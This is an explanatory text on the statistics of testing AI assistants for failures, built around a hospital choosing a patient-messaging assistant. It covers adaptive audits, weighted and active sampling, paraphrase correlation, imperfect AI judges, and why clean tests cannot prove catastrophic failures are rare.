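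Betting that the assistant never fails turns $1 into $10 after only 114 passes, the length of the zero-failure test, but loses everything at the first failure. When both failure rates are known, the best bet is the likelihood ratio. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) prove that it has the fastest expected growth on a logarithmic scale in *E-valuator*, which uses these methods to stop failing AI agents early. A player who doesn't know the true rate can change the bet as results come in, estimating the rate from past trials and betting on that estimate in the next one.

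A third freedom is to choose the next test message based on the previous answers. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality by itself allows an experimenter to stop or continue, but not to change the rest of the experiment. Changes are safe only if each new bet would be unprofitable on average under the hypothesis, given everything that has happened so far. The hypothesis must therefore still make sense when the tester is deliberately looking for failures.

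### Adaptive audits

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who test AI systems often examine only 10 to 50 cases and decide which ones, and how many, as they go. For example, a nurse who sees two poor answers about insulin will ask more questions about insulin. The average result of such an audit is not a reliable estimate of the model's average performance, so Zhou, Vossler and colleagues instead test whether the model has a failure mode. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of use and on which the model's average score is below a stated threshold.

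Their audit tests two hypotheses at once. One, the "model's null", is that no failure mode exists. The auditor bets against it by choosing a group of inputs on which the model looks weak, drawing a case at random from that group and scoring the model's answer. If the auditor's money reaches $20, the auditor concludes, with at most a 5% chance of error, that the model has a failure mode.

The "auditor's null" is the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m trials and will test only failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means the model has passed this audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before trial m, because an auditor who has found nothing might still find a failure mode in the remaining trials. The betting therefore starts at trial m. For instance, if the threshold is 85% accuracy and the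 bet is on 95%, the model needs at least 27 correct answers from that point to pass. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so running both tests doesn't increase the total risk of a false rejection.

**Passing an audit shows that a model is robust only if the auditor would have found any failure mode that existed.** Formally, whenever a failure mode exists, the groups the auditor chooses must eventually have scores below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. Random sampling combined with a good enough statistical model of the scores can satisfy the condition, as can some algorithms that balance exploring new groups against returning to weak ones. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and a buyer with a budget of 40 trials can't verify that its auditor is good enough.

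The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions with simulated scores, so the true accuracy on each kind of question was known. The threshold was 85%. In three versions, the simulated model was weak in chemistry, with accuracies of 25–40% in the worst and 60–77% in the mildest. In a fourth, it had no weakness. The main automated auditor wasn't given the subject of each question. It predicted the model's accuracy from the question's text and was retrained after every new score. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 audits for each setting, with up to 250 questions per audit.

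The best of the four betting methods estimated the failure rate as it went and spread its stake over several possible starting points. Spreading the stake helps because an auditor may need a while to find a weakness, and early losing bets would otherwise use up most of the money. Adaptive auditors found the weaknesses much more often than auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, or 2,268 items. The system agreed with them on 88% of items overall but on only 58% in the worst category, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the same betting method again detected failure most often. Only an auditor given the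 weak categories in advance needed fewer cases.

Zhou and colleagues report that audits can sometimes reach a rigorous conclusion with as few as 20 observations. In the first experiment, an "oracle" auditor that knew the failure mode in advance needed as few as 15 to 25. Audits can be this short because the failures are common within the group. If the model gets most chemistry questions wrong, three wrong answers in a row can be enough to show that its accuracy there is below 85%. But an assistant that fails on 2% of messages fails only once in 50 messages on average, so no method can detect the problem that quickly.

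In the experiments, auditors with fixed plans frequently passed models that had a failure mode. Those results were mathematically correct, since the models had passed those audits, but a buyer could easily mistake them for evidence of robustness. When a model had no weakness, the better auditors needed substantially more trials to pass it than the weaker ones did, because they kept finding the areas where it performed relatively poorly. If a seller offers a passed audit as evidence, the hospital should ask what weaknesses the same auditor has found in models known to have them.

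### Oversampling difficult cases and weighting the results

A buyer can also concentrate on difficult cases and still estimate the overall failure rate. The simplest way is stratified sampling, in which the hospital chooses how many messages to draw from each stratum and weights each stratum's failure rate by its true share of traffic.

Most of the benefit comes from giving more trials to the strata where results vary most. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the best number of trials for a stratum is proportional to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its results. For pass-or-fail results, the standard deviation is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). With the hospital's four strata, this gives:

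| Stratum | Share of messages | Failure rate | Best share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments and paperwork | 50% | 0.1% | 27% |
| General health questions | 25% | 0.2% | 19% |
| Medicines | 15% | 1.0% | 26% |
| Symptoms | 10% | 2.5% | 27% |

This allocation needs about a third fewer trials than simple random sampling for an equally precise estimate. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its traffic would save only about 1%. The hospital has to guess the failure rates before the test, perhaps from a pilot. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

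Without the weights, the failure rate measured in these trials would on average be twice the true rate. The hospital also can't use the rule of "at most five failures", because the failures no longer count equally. One failure on paperwork represents about five times as much traffic as one on symptoms. It would need a confidence bound designed for weighted results.

Active testing goes further by choosing each test message individually. A second model, called a surrogate, takes less compute to run and predicts where the model under test will probably do badly, and the tester samples those cases more often. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) made this practical for large models by giving the surrogate a few labeled examples in its prompt and then leaving it unchanged, instead of retraining it after each new label as earlier methods did.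 The surrogate could be a tenth the size of the model under test, and the tester didn't need that model's answers to choose which cases to label.

They tested the method on older open models, mainly Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and on tasks such as recognizing hate speech. For the same number of labels, the squared error of the estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling, and the median reduction in the main comparison was 32%. A random sample's squared error is inversely proportional to its size, so a 32% reduction saves about a third of the labeling cost.

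The method failed on one combination of model and dataset because the dataset contained wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the model seemed to do worst, 75% had the wrong label. A tester who looks for surprising failures will also find the judges' mistakes more often than one who samples at random, so the hospital should have a second nurse check the failures that active testing finds.

Berrada and colleagues studied tasks with a short list of possible answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that adaptations of the same method did no better than random sampling when models wrote free text. The method gives each case a weight that grows as its chance of selection shrinks. If the surrogate wrongly scores a case as easy, the case is unlikely to be selected, but if the tester does draw it, its large weight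 can make it dominate the estimate.

Their alternative again divides the questions into strata, this time by how much the surrogate's answers differ in meaning when it answers each question ten times. The tester then applies an approximate version of Neyman's rule and samples at random within each stratum. On four benchmarks, with models including the GPT-5.4 series, this saved 22.9% of the labeling budget on average. The method needs only the model's outputs, so a buyer with black-box access can also use it.

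*CELEUS* (2026) combines uneven sampling with an e-process, which lets the tester stop at any time. It reached a given precision with 54% to 62% fewer judged cases than the methods it was compared with. But it doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the model has to answer every message in the pool before the tester chooses which answers to judge. The pool also has to be large. With 10,000 messages, the allowance for the difference between the pool and future traffic is about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, nearly the whole gap between the hospital's two rates. With a million messages, it is 0.14 points.

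All these corrections require knowing how likely each case was to enter the sample. This is known if a random number generator with recorded settings chose the cases, but not if an auditor followed hunches. If an auditor picks 50 messages by instinct and finds ten failures, the failure rate in ordinary use could be 0.1% or 10%, because nobody knows how likely the auditor was to pick each message. A larger audit of the same kind wouldn't resolve this. As with failures found through deliberate attacks, the hospital should leave these ten out of the count for its contract. But if they show that the assistant gives dangerous advice about insulin, the hospital can still refuse the assistant or keep it away from such questions, whatever its overall failure rate.

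## Correlated trials and imperfect scoring

The risks calculated for the hospital's test of 462 answers hold only if the trials are independent and the judge scores every answer correctly. Real tests often break both conditions. A team that is short of patient messages may add paraphrases of the ones it has, and a tired nurse or an AI judge will overlook some failures and flag some good answers. These problems change the chances of a wrong decision, even though the count of failures will still look normal.

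### What a paraphrase is worth

Suppose the hospital has only 77 usable messages, so the team writes five paraphrases of each to reach 462 trials. If the assistant misunderstands a question about insulin, it will probably misunderstand the paraphrases too. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are within a group made up of a message and its paraphrases. It is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if all the answers in a group pass or fail together.

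For groups of m trials, correlation multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The formula comes from the variance of a group's total, which is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Each covariance is ρ times as large as a variance. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of six and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2, so the 462 trials are about as informative as 231 independent ones.

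That is good enough for rough planning, but the hospital can't use it in a sampling plan, because half of its plan would be 231 trials with two and a half failures allowed. Rounding down to two gives a consumer's risk of 16%, and rounding up to three gives 32%. Kaur also warns against calculating an exact confidence bound from an effective sample size, because the bound is defined for a whole number of independent trials.

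The beta-binomial model avoids the rounding. It gives each message its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and parameters p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, and treats the answers to that message as independent. For the 77 groups of six, it gives a consumer's risk of 19.5% instead of 10.0% and a producer's risk of 8.7% instead of 3.0%, so the paraphrases increase both risks. The hospital needs this model whenever it groups its trials and the decision depends on a few failures. It doesn't need the model if it draws each message separately from the log and collects one answer to each. Each trial then fails with probability p, and the ordinary binomial calculation is correct even if a few kinds of message cause nearly all the failures.

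Paraphrases can be far more alike than a ρ of 0.2 implies. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents break EU law while carrying out ordinary office requests, such as summarizing dashcam footage for an insurer. People wrote 60 requests, a language model wrote nine variations of each, and each of the 600 was run ten times. For six of the seven models, allowing for the grouping of each request with its variations made the confidence interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide as the standard one. Squaring those ratios gives a design effect of about 6 to 9, and a ρ of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The 600 requests were about as informative as 65 to 100 independent ones, so the 540 variations added little to the original 60.

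### Four prompts or four responses

Repeated answers to the same prompt cause the same problem, and they also make it easy to confuse the failure rate per prompt with the failure rate per response. Claude 2's 2023 model card, for example, reports four harmful prompts out of 328. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, which is sound because the prompts are the independent units. However, the interval does not apply to the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

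According to the card, about half of the responses were affected in one of the four cases, which would be two or three out of five. The other three prompts each had one to five harmful responses, so the total was between 5 and 18, for a rate per response of 0.30% to 1.10% across all 1,640 responses. Dividing four by 1,640 gives 0.24%, which is below that range.

The rate per prompt also depends on how many responses the tester collects. With fifty responses to each prompt instead of five, more of the 328 prompts would probably have failed at least once, even with the same model.

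### How many prompts can fail

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts from AIR-Bench, a benchmark of risky requests based on company policies and regulations. With three responses per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures, and a few pairs produced most of the failures. Broadwater then took 20 to 100 responses per prompt, depending on the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's wording is). Many pairs that had looked safe now failed occasionally, and most estimates stabilized only after 20 to 50 responses.

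Broadwater concludes that testing with few responses systematically underestimates risk, but a much larger follow-up suggests a narrower conclusion. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts on two small open models, first with five responses per prompt and then with 150 in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
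|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Harmful responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 responses each | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 responses each | 1,554 | 290 |

Collecting thirty times as many responses hardly changed the failure rate, but it doubled the number of prompts known to cause failures for one model and more than tripled it for the other. A few responses per prompt are therefore enough to estimate the overall rate, which the hospital's contract depends on, but they are a poor way to identify dangerous messages. The hospital will also want to know which messages are dangerous if many patients send nearly the same message, or if people can resend a message until they get the answer they want.

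Qwen's failures all came from 27% of the prompts, and Gemma's from 5%. Fitting a beta-binomial model to the five-response results gives a ρ of about 0.63 for Qwen and 0.48 for Gemma, or design effects of about 3.5 and 2.9. The fitted model predicts that about 1,450 prompts would fail at least once in 150 responses from Qwen, fairly close to the actual 1,554. For Gemma it predicts about 210, well short of the actual 290, so Gemma has more prompts that fail very rarely than the beta-binomial model predicts. A hospital that relies on a fitted ρ should check it against runs with more responses per prompt.

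To find more of the dangerous prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the five-response results to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning. Among prompts that had not yet failed, the 10% it ranked riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. Random selection of the same number of prompts would find 10%.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a single response to a prompt differs from the model's usual response. The study used 876 harmful requests, four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and 20 responses per request at four temperatures. An AI judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response disagreed with the majority of the 20 for 7.5% of requests. The rate fell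 to 4.9% with three responses and 2.2% with ten.

A single response disagreed with the majority of five for 1.3% of requests at temperature zero and 9.7% at temperature one. The hospital should therefore test at the temperature it will use in service. It should also not use Larsen's majority rule to judge safety, because that rule would count a request as safe even if two in five patients who sent it got a harmful answer.

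### New messages or more answers

If every answer costs the same to judge, the hospital should always use a new message rather than repeat an old one. But a new message can cost extra, for instance because a nurse has to read the patient's record before judging anything. Let A be the cost of preparing a message and B the cost of judging one answer. With N messages and m answers to each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

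p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) / N,

and the total cost is N(A + mB). More answers per message reduce only the (1 − ρ)/m part, while more messages reduce everything. Minimizing the variance for a fixed total cost gives

m = √((A/B) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Suppose reading the record takes four minutes, judging each answer takes one, and ρ is 0.5. Collecting two answers per message is then best, but it saves only 10% of the nurse's time compared with collecting one. A second answer is worthwhile only if A/B is more than 2ρ/(1 − ρ). With Qwen's ρ of 0.63, preparing a message would have to take at least 3.4 times as long as judging an answer. Because the saving is so small, most buyers would do better to collect one answer per message and keep the simple binomial plan. Repeats make more sense when new messages are hard to find, such as those in an uncommon language, or when the hospital wants to examine one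 dangerous question closely.

### What a fallible judge does to the count

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes. A share p of the answers are failures, and the judge flags some of them correctly. The other 1 − p are acceptable, and the judge flags some of those by mistake. The expected share of flagged answers is therefore

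r = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The test counts flagged answers, so its chance of accepting an assistant depends on r instead of p. The table shows the effect on the hospital's plan.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged at p0 (0.5%) | Chance of accepting at p0 | Flagged at p1 (2%) | Chance of accepting at p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.50% | 97% | 2.00% | 10% |
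| 50% | 100% | 0.25% | 99.9% | 1.00% | 68% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.55% | 96% | 1.90% | 13% |
| 90% | 99% | 1.45% | 34% | 2.78% | 1% |

A judge who misses half of all failures raises the consumer's risk from 10% to 68%. With that judge, an assistant would have to fail 4% of the time before the hospital had a 90% chance of rejecting it.

The last row is more surprising. With a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the hospital would reject a good assistant two times in three. At the acceptable failure rate there are 199 good answers for every bad one, so a 1% rate of false alarms produces more than twice as many flags as the real failures do.

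A second nurse could reread the flagged answers and clear any that are acceptable. A good assistant would have only about seven flagged answers in a test. If the second nurse is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, a good assistant passes 99% of the time. But either nurse can now let a real failure through, so the consumer's risk rises to 24%. Reducing the number of allowed failures from five to four lowers that risk to 13%, and a good assistant still passes about 95% of the time.

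AI judges are cheaper than nurses, but some are much less accurate than the judges in the table. One of the Broadwaters scored 200 responses without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. The judge had caught 76% of the failures, and its published precision and agreement imply that it passed about 84% of the acceptable responses. At those rates, it would flag 16.6% of answers from an assistant with the hospital's acceptable failure rate and 17.5% from one with the rejectable rate, a difference too small for any affordable test to detect.

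But in the main experiment this judge flagged only 0.63% of Gemma's responses, so it can't have been wrongly flagging 16% of the acceptable ones there. Nearly half of the 200 responses were failures, and the rest probably included many borderline cases. A judge's specificity depends on the answers it scores, so the hospital has to measure it on answers like those in its own test.

Results also depend on which judge scores the responses. In Larsen's study, two AI judges scored the same 35,005 responses. One labeled 5.6% of them as full compliance and the other 8.3%. One judge also gave different labels to identical responses. In 154 cases, Qwen 2.5 had given exactly the same response five times, and the judge's labels were mixed in nine of them.

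### Correcting the count

If the hospital knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for r to recover the true failure rate:

p = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 145 of 10,000 answers as failures, the corrected failure rate is (0.0145 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.51%.

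The hospital could also account for the judge's errors in the plan. It would then need about 970 answers, with up to 20 flags allowed, to distinguish a flagged rate of 1.45% from one of 2.78% at the same risks as before. That is twice the original number of answers, because false alarms reduce the ratio between the two rates from four to less than two.

The correction depends on the judge's error rates, and small mistakes in those rates can change the result substantially. If the specificity in the example were 99.5% instead of 99%, the corrected failure rate would be 1.06%. If it were 98.5%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. The hospital can estimate the error rates from a calibration sample of answers that both nurses and the AI judge have scored, but it then has to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

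Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into an acceptance test. The buyer first calculates r₁, the share of answers the judge should flag if the model is exactly at the rejectable rate. It then accepts the model only if the actual share is below

r₁ − z × √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n + p1² × s(1 − s)/f + (1 − p1)² × t(1 − t)/g ).

Here n is the number of answers that only the AI judge has scored, s is the judge's estimated sensitivity, t is its estimated false-alarm rate, and f and g are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the calibration sample. The multiplier z depends on the consumer's risk and is 1.28 for a risk of 10%. The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error of the test, and the other two come from calibration.

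Suppose the AI judge scores 10,000 answers, and the calibration sample contains 100 failures and 1,000 acceptable answers. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the threshold is a flagged share of 2.33%. Without the calibration terms, it would be 2.57%. An assistant at the acceptable rate, with about 1.45% of its answers flagged, passes almost every time. But with only 100 acceptable answers in the calibration sample, the threshold drops to 1.51%, and the same assistant fails more than a quarter of the time. Greater uncertainty about the judge's accuracy makes the test stricter, which protects the buyer but increases the seller's risk of having an acceptable assistant rejected.

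Feng and colleagues describe this control of the consumer's risk as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. They also warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. Their main simulation used a rejectable rate of 25%, far above the hospital's 2%. The tests kept false acceptances at the intended 5% in that simulation and on real data about toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers.

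### When an AI judge saves human work

If between 0.5% and 2% of answers are failures, nurses would have to read 5,000 to 20,000 random answers to find the 100 failures for the example's calibration sample, while the original test needs only 462 nurse judgments. The hospital might find failures with less reading by using an older or weaker assistant, but the judge may detect that assistant's mistakes more easily.

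Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, one judge scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. Correcting both models' results with the same calibration sample led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The correction divides by the judge's quality, so a weak judge magnifies any calibration error. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one. A buyer should therefore calibrate the judge on answers from the model it is buying, and not accept accuracy figures that the seller measured on another model.

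Lee and colleagues work out when human labels are better used to calibrate an AI judge than to measure the failure rate directly, assuming the judge can score unlimited answers for free. For calibration to be the better use, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 98.1% on both when the true failure rate is 2%, and at least 99.5% when it is 0.5%. The requirement is so strict because, when false alarms are more common than failures, measuring the false alarms takes more labels than measuring the failures.

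Current judges often fall short even on easier problems. Lee and colleagues tested seven of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark. The study's corrected 95% intervals for win rates on Chatbot Arena contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide for the hospital to distinguish rates 1.5 points apart.

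Prediction-powered inference makes less demanding use of an AI judge. Nurses score a random sample of the answers, and the AI judge scores all of them. The estimated failure rate is

nurses' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample).

If the nurses' sample contains unusually few bad answers, the judge will probably have flagged a smaller share of answers there than elsewhere, and the second term then raises the estimate. The weight λ is chosen to minimize the estimate's variance, so with a useless judge it is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the nurses' scores. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed reliable with poor judges, and Feng and colleagues found that it usually rejected fewer good models than their own test. Lee and colleagues point out that the estimate becomes biased if the human-scored answers have a different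 failure rate from the rest. The hospital can prevent this bias by having the nurses score a random sample of the test's answers.

The judge saves a share of the nurses' work equal to the square of the correlation between its verdicts and theirs. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, that share is 28% at the acceptable rate and 57% at the rejectable rate. With so few failures in the sample, the usual confidence intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable, so the hospital should simulate its exact procedure at both rates before relying on it.

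All these methods assume the nurses' scores are correct. If the nurses all miss the same drug interaction, calibrating against their scores won't reveal it. Having two nurses score part of the sample separately would show how often they disagree, and a pharmacist could settle those cases. The hospital should also choose its AI judge using different answers from those it uses for calibration. Otherwise it will tend to pick a judge that did well on the calibration sample partly by chance, and will overestimate its accuracy.

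## What a test without failures shows about catastrophic failures

Suppose the hospital's nurses judge 2,995 answers and find no critical failures, meaning no answers that could cause a death. By the rule of three, this excludes a critical failure rate above 0.1% at 95% confidence. But the assistant will answer a million messages a year, so a rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 1,000 potentially fatal answers a year. The same result would be quite reassuring if the failures being counted were only clumsy or incomplete answers.

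### The chance of at least one failure

With ordinary failures, the hospital cares about their share of all answers. With critical failures, it cares whether there will be any. If each of N answers fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is very close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small.

| Critical failure rate | Expected in a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of none in 2,995 trials |
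|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 99.97% |

An assistant that gives ten potentially fatal answers a year would complete this test without a critical failure 97% of the time.

The volume of use hardly affected the plan for ordinary failures, but it matters a great deal for critical ones. To keep the chance of any critical failure in a year to at most 5%, the rate must be no higher than about one in 19.5 million messages. Showing that at 95% confidence would take about 58 million trials without a critical failure, which is as many messages as the hospital handles in 58 years. A hospital with half as many patients would need half as many trials, but that would still be 58 years of its own messages.

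Some queries are riskier than others, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own failure probability and multiply the chances of passing to get the chance that none fails. They note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

### Why the ordinary plan breaks down

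A sampling plan compares the number of failures in a test with a limit, but critical failures are too rare for this to work. At a rate of one in 100,000, the hospital's 462 trials would have an average of 0.005 critical failures. Good and bad models would both almost certainly have none, so no limit could separate them.

The plan also needs a usage distribution that is accurate for the kinds of messages that cause critical failures. Suppose one message in 50,000 comes from a transplant patient asking about a particular drug, and the assistant answers half of these questions dangerously. That makes ten critical failures a year, but a test of 2,995 messages has a 94% chance of containing no such question. If the hospital opens a transplant clinic and these questions become five times as common, so do the critical failures, although the overall mix of messages looks the same.

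An acceptable rate is also harder to set for catastrophic failures. The board could accept 5,000 rule-breaking answers a year, but it is unlikely to want to publish an acceptable number of deaths. No finite test can show that a rate is zero, however, so if the board doesn't set an acceptable rate, whoever runs the test will have to.

Finally, one critical failure can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $100 to put right and a critical failure does $10 million of harm. The hospital is choosing between two assistants:

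| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures a year | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Critical failures a year | 0 | 2 |
| Expected loss from ordinary failures | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss from critical failures | $0 | $20 million |

In a test of 2,995 messages, A would have about 15 ordinary failures and B about three. The chance that B would also have a critical failure is 0.6%. The hospital would therefore nearly always choose B, although B's expected loss is 40 times as high.

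### The argument from software reliability

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft and trains. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour for systems on civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could ever show that software met this requirement.

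Their argument starts with an observer who knows nothing about the system. In terms of trials, such an observer might have a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by (1 − p)^n, the probability of the result at each rate. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, the new distribution is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The probability that the next m trials are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^m over this distribution:

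∫ (1 − p)^m × (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), with p running from 0 to 1.

When m equals n, this is just over one half, so **a run of clean trials gives only about an even chance of another clean run of the same length.** For the hospital, 2,995 clean trials give an even chance of no failures in about the next 26 hours of messages, and a 0.3% chance of none in the year. A 95% chance of a clean year would require 19 million clean trials. This is lower than the earlier figure of 58 million because it averages over the observer's beliefs about the failure rate instead of guarding against one particular bad rate.

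Under an ignorant prior, a hospital assistant is as likely to fail on 90% of messages as on almost none. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this is unrealistic, so they also asked what an observer would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. In their most favorable example, the observer gives it a 46% chance before the test, and the 1,000 hours raise this to 50%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior, and they argue that better statistics can't change this because the test provides too little evidence.

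Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a 10^−9 chance of failing in a ten-hour mission fails about once in 10^10 hours, so a tester would wait over a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

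Butler and Finelli found one exception, which matters for AI. Testing can take far less time if a system receives inputs rarely in service but can process them quickly in a test. A system that receives one input a month in service but processes each in a tenth of a second could be tested in 16 days. An assistant can also answer messages much faster than patients send them, so computer time needn't be an obstacle. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also determine whether each output is correct. At five minutes each, judging 58 million answers would take one nurse about 2,400 years of full-time work. An AI judge with 99% specificity would produce over half a million false alarms for nurses to check. The test would also need 58 years of old messages, which the hospital doesn't have.

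Even if a seller fixes each failure it finds, reaching a very low failure rate can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement in one program after its first six repairs and estimated that it would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement. Finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse without limit. The same caution applies to retraining a model, which may change its answers on subjects unrelated to the original failure.

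### Driving to a conclusion

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

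That case requires the fewest miles, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Showing the same improvement for reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If nobody had died in crashes involving its cars, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would be almost exactly the 2013 rate for human drivers. But Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so its mileage can't be treated as the 275 million death-free miles needed to match that rate.

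The combined count is still informative. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from its benchmark for human drivers. Even the 95% upper bound for a count of three, about eight crashes, is far below 58. A few severe events can therefore be enough for a comparison if the alternative would have produced many more. The hospital has no such large difference to detect if it wants to know whether its assistant will cause one death a year or none.

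These miles also don't fully support the claim people might want to make from them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance and that the counts of catastrophic crashes are small. Critics also want more evaluations independent of the company. And Waymo collected these miles while carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could demonstrate safety before the public used the cars, and they were right to be pessimistic about that.

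### How much a clean benchmark can prove

Kaur uses the same arithmetic to set limits on what AI developers may claim. A test's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result, within a fixed budget, can change the odds that the failure rate is elevated rather than acceptable. Reassuring and incriminating results have separate ceilings. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result is no failures.

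Suppose the elevated rate is p and the acceptable rate is half of it. A clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is bad by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

With AdvBench's 520 prompts and an elevated failure rate of 0.1%, a test without failures multiplies the odds that the model is bad by 0.77. A buyer who thought beforehand that the model was equally likely to be bad or good should then lower the probability that it is bad from 50% to about 44%. Once the answers have been reduced to passes and failures, further analysis of those results can't provide more evidence.

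The boundary rate is the failure rate below which even the largest feasible test cannot change the odds by a required factor. If N is the largest feasible number of trials and the odds must fall to a fraction τ of their earlier value, it is approximately

−ln(τ) / (N/2).

With 100,000 trials and a requirement only to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000, which would mean 14 critical failures a year at the hospital. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence.

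The table shows how many trials without failures each claim requires. Any number of these trials is enough for the weakest claim, an upper bound on the failure rate.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that the model is bad have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
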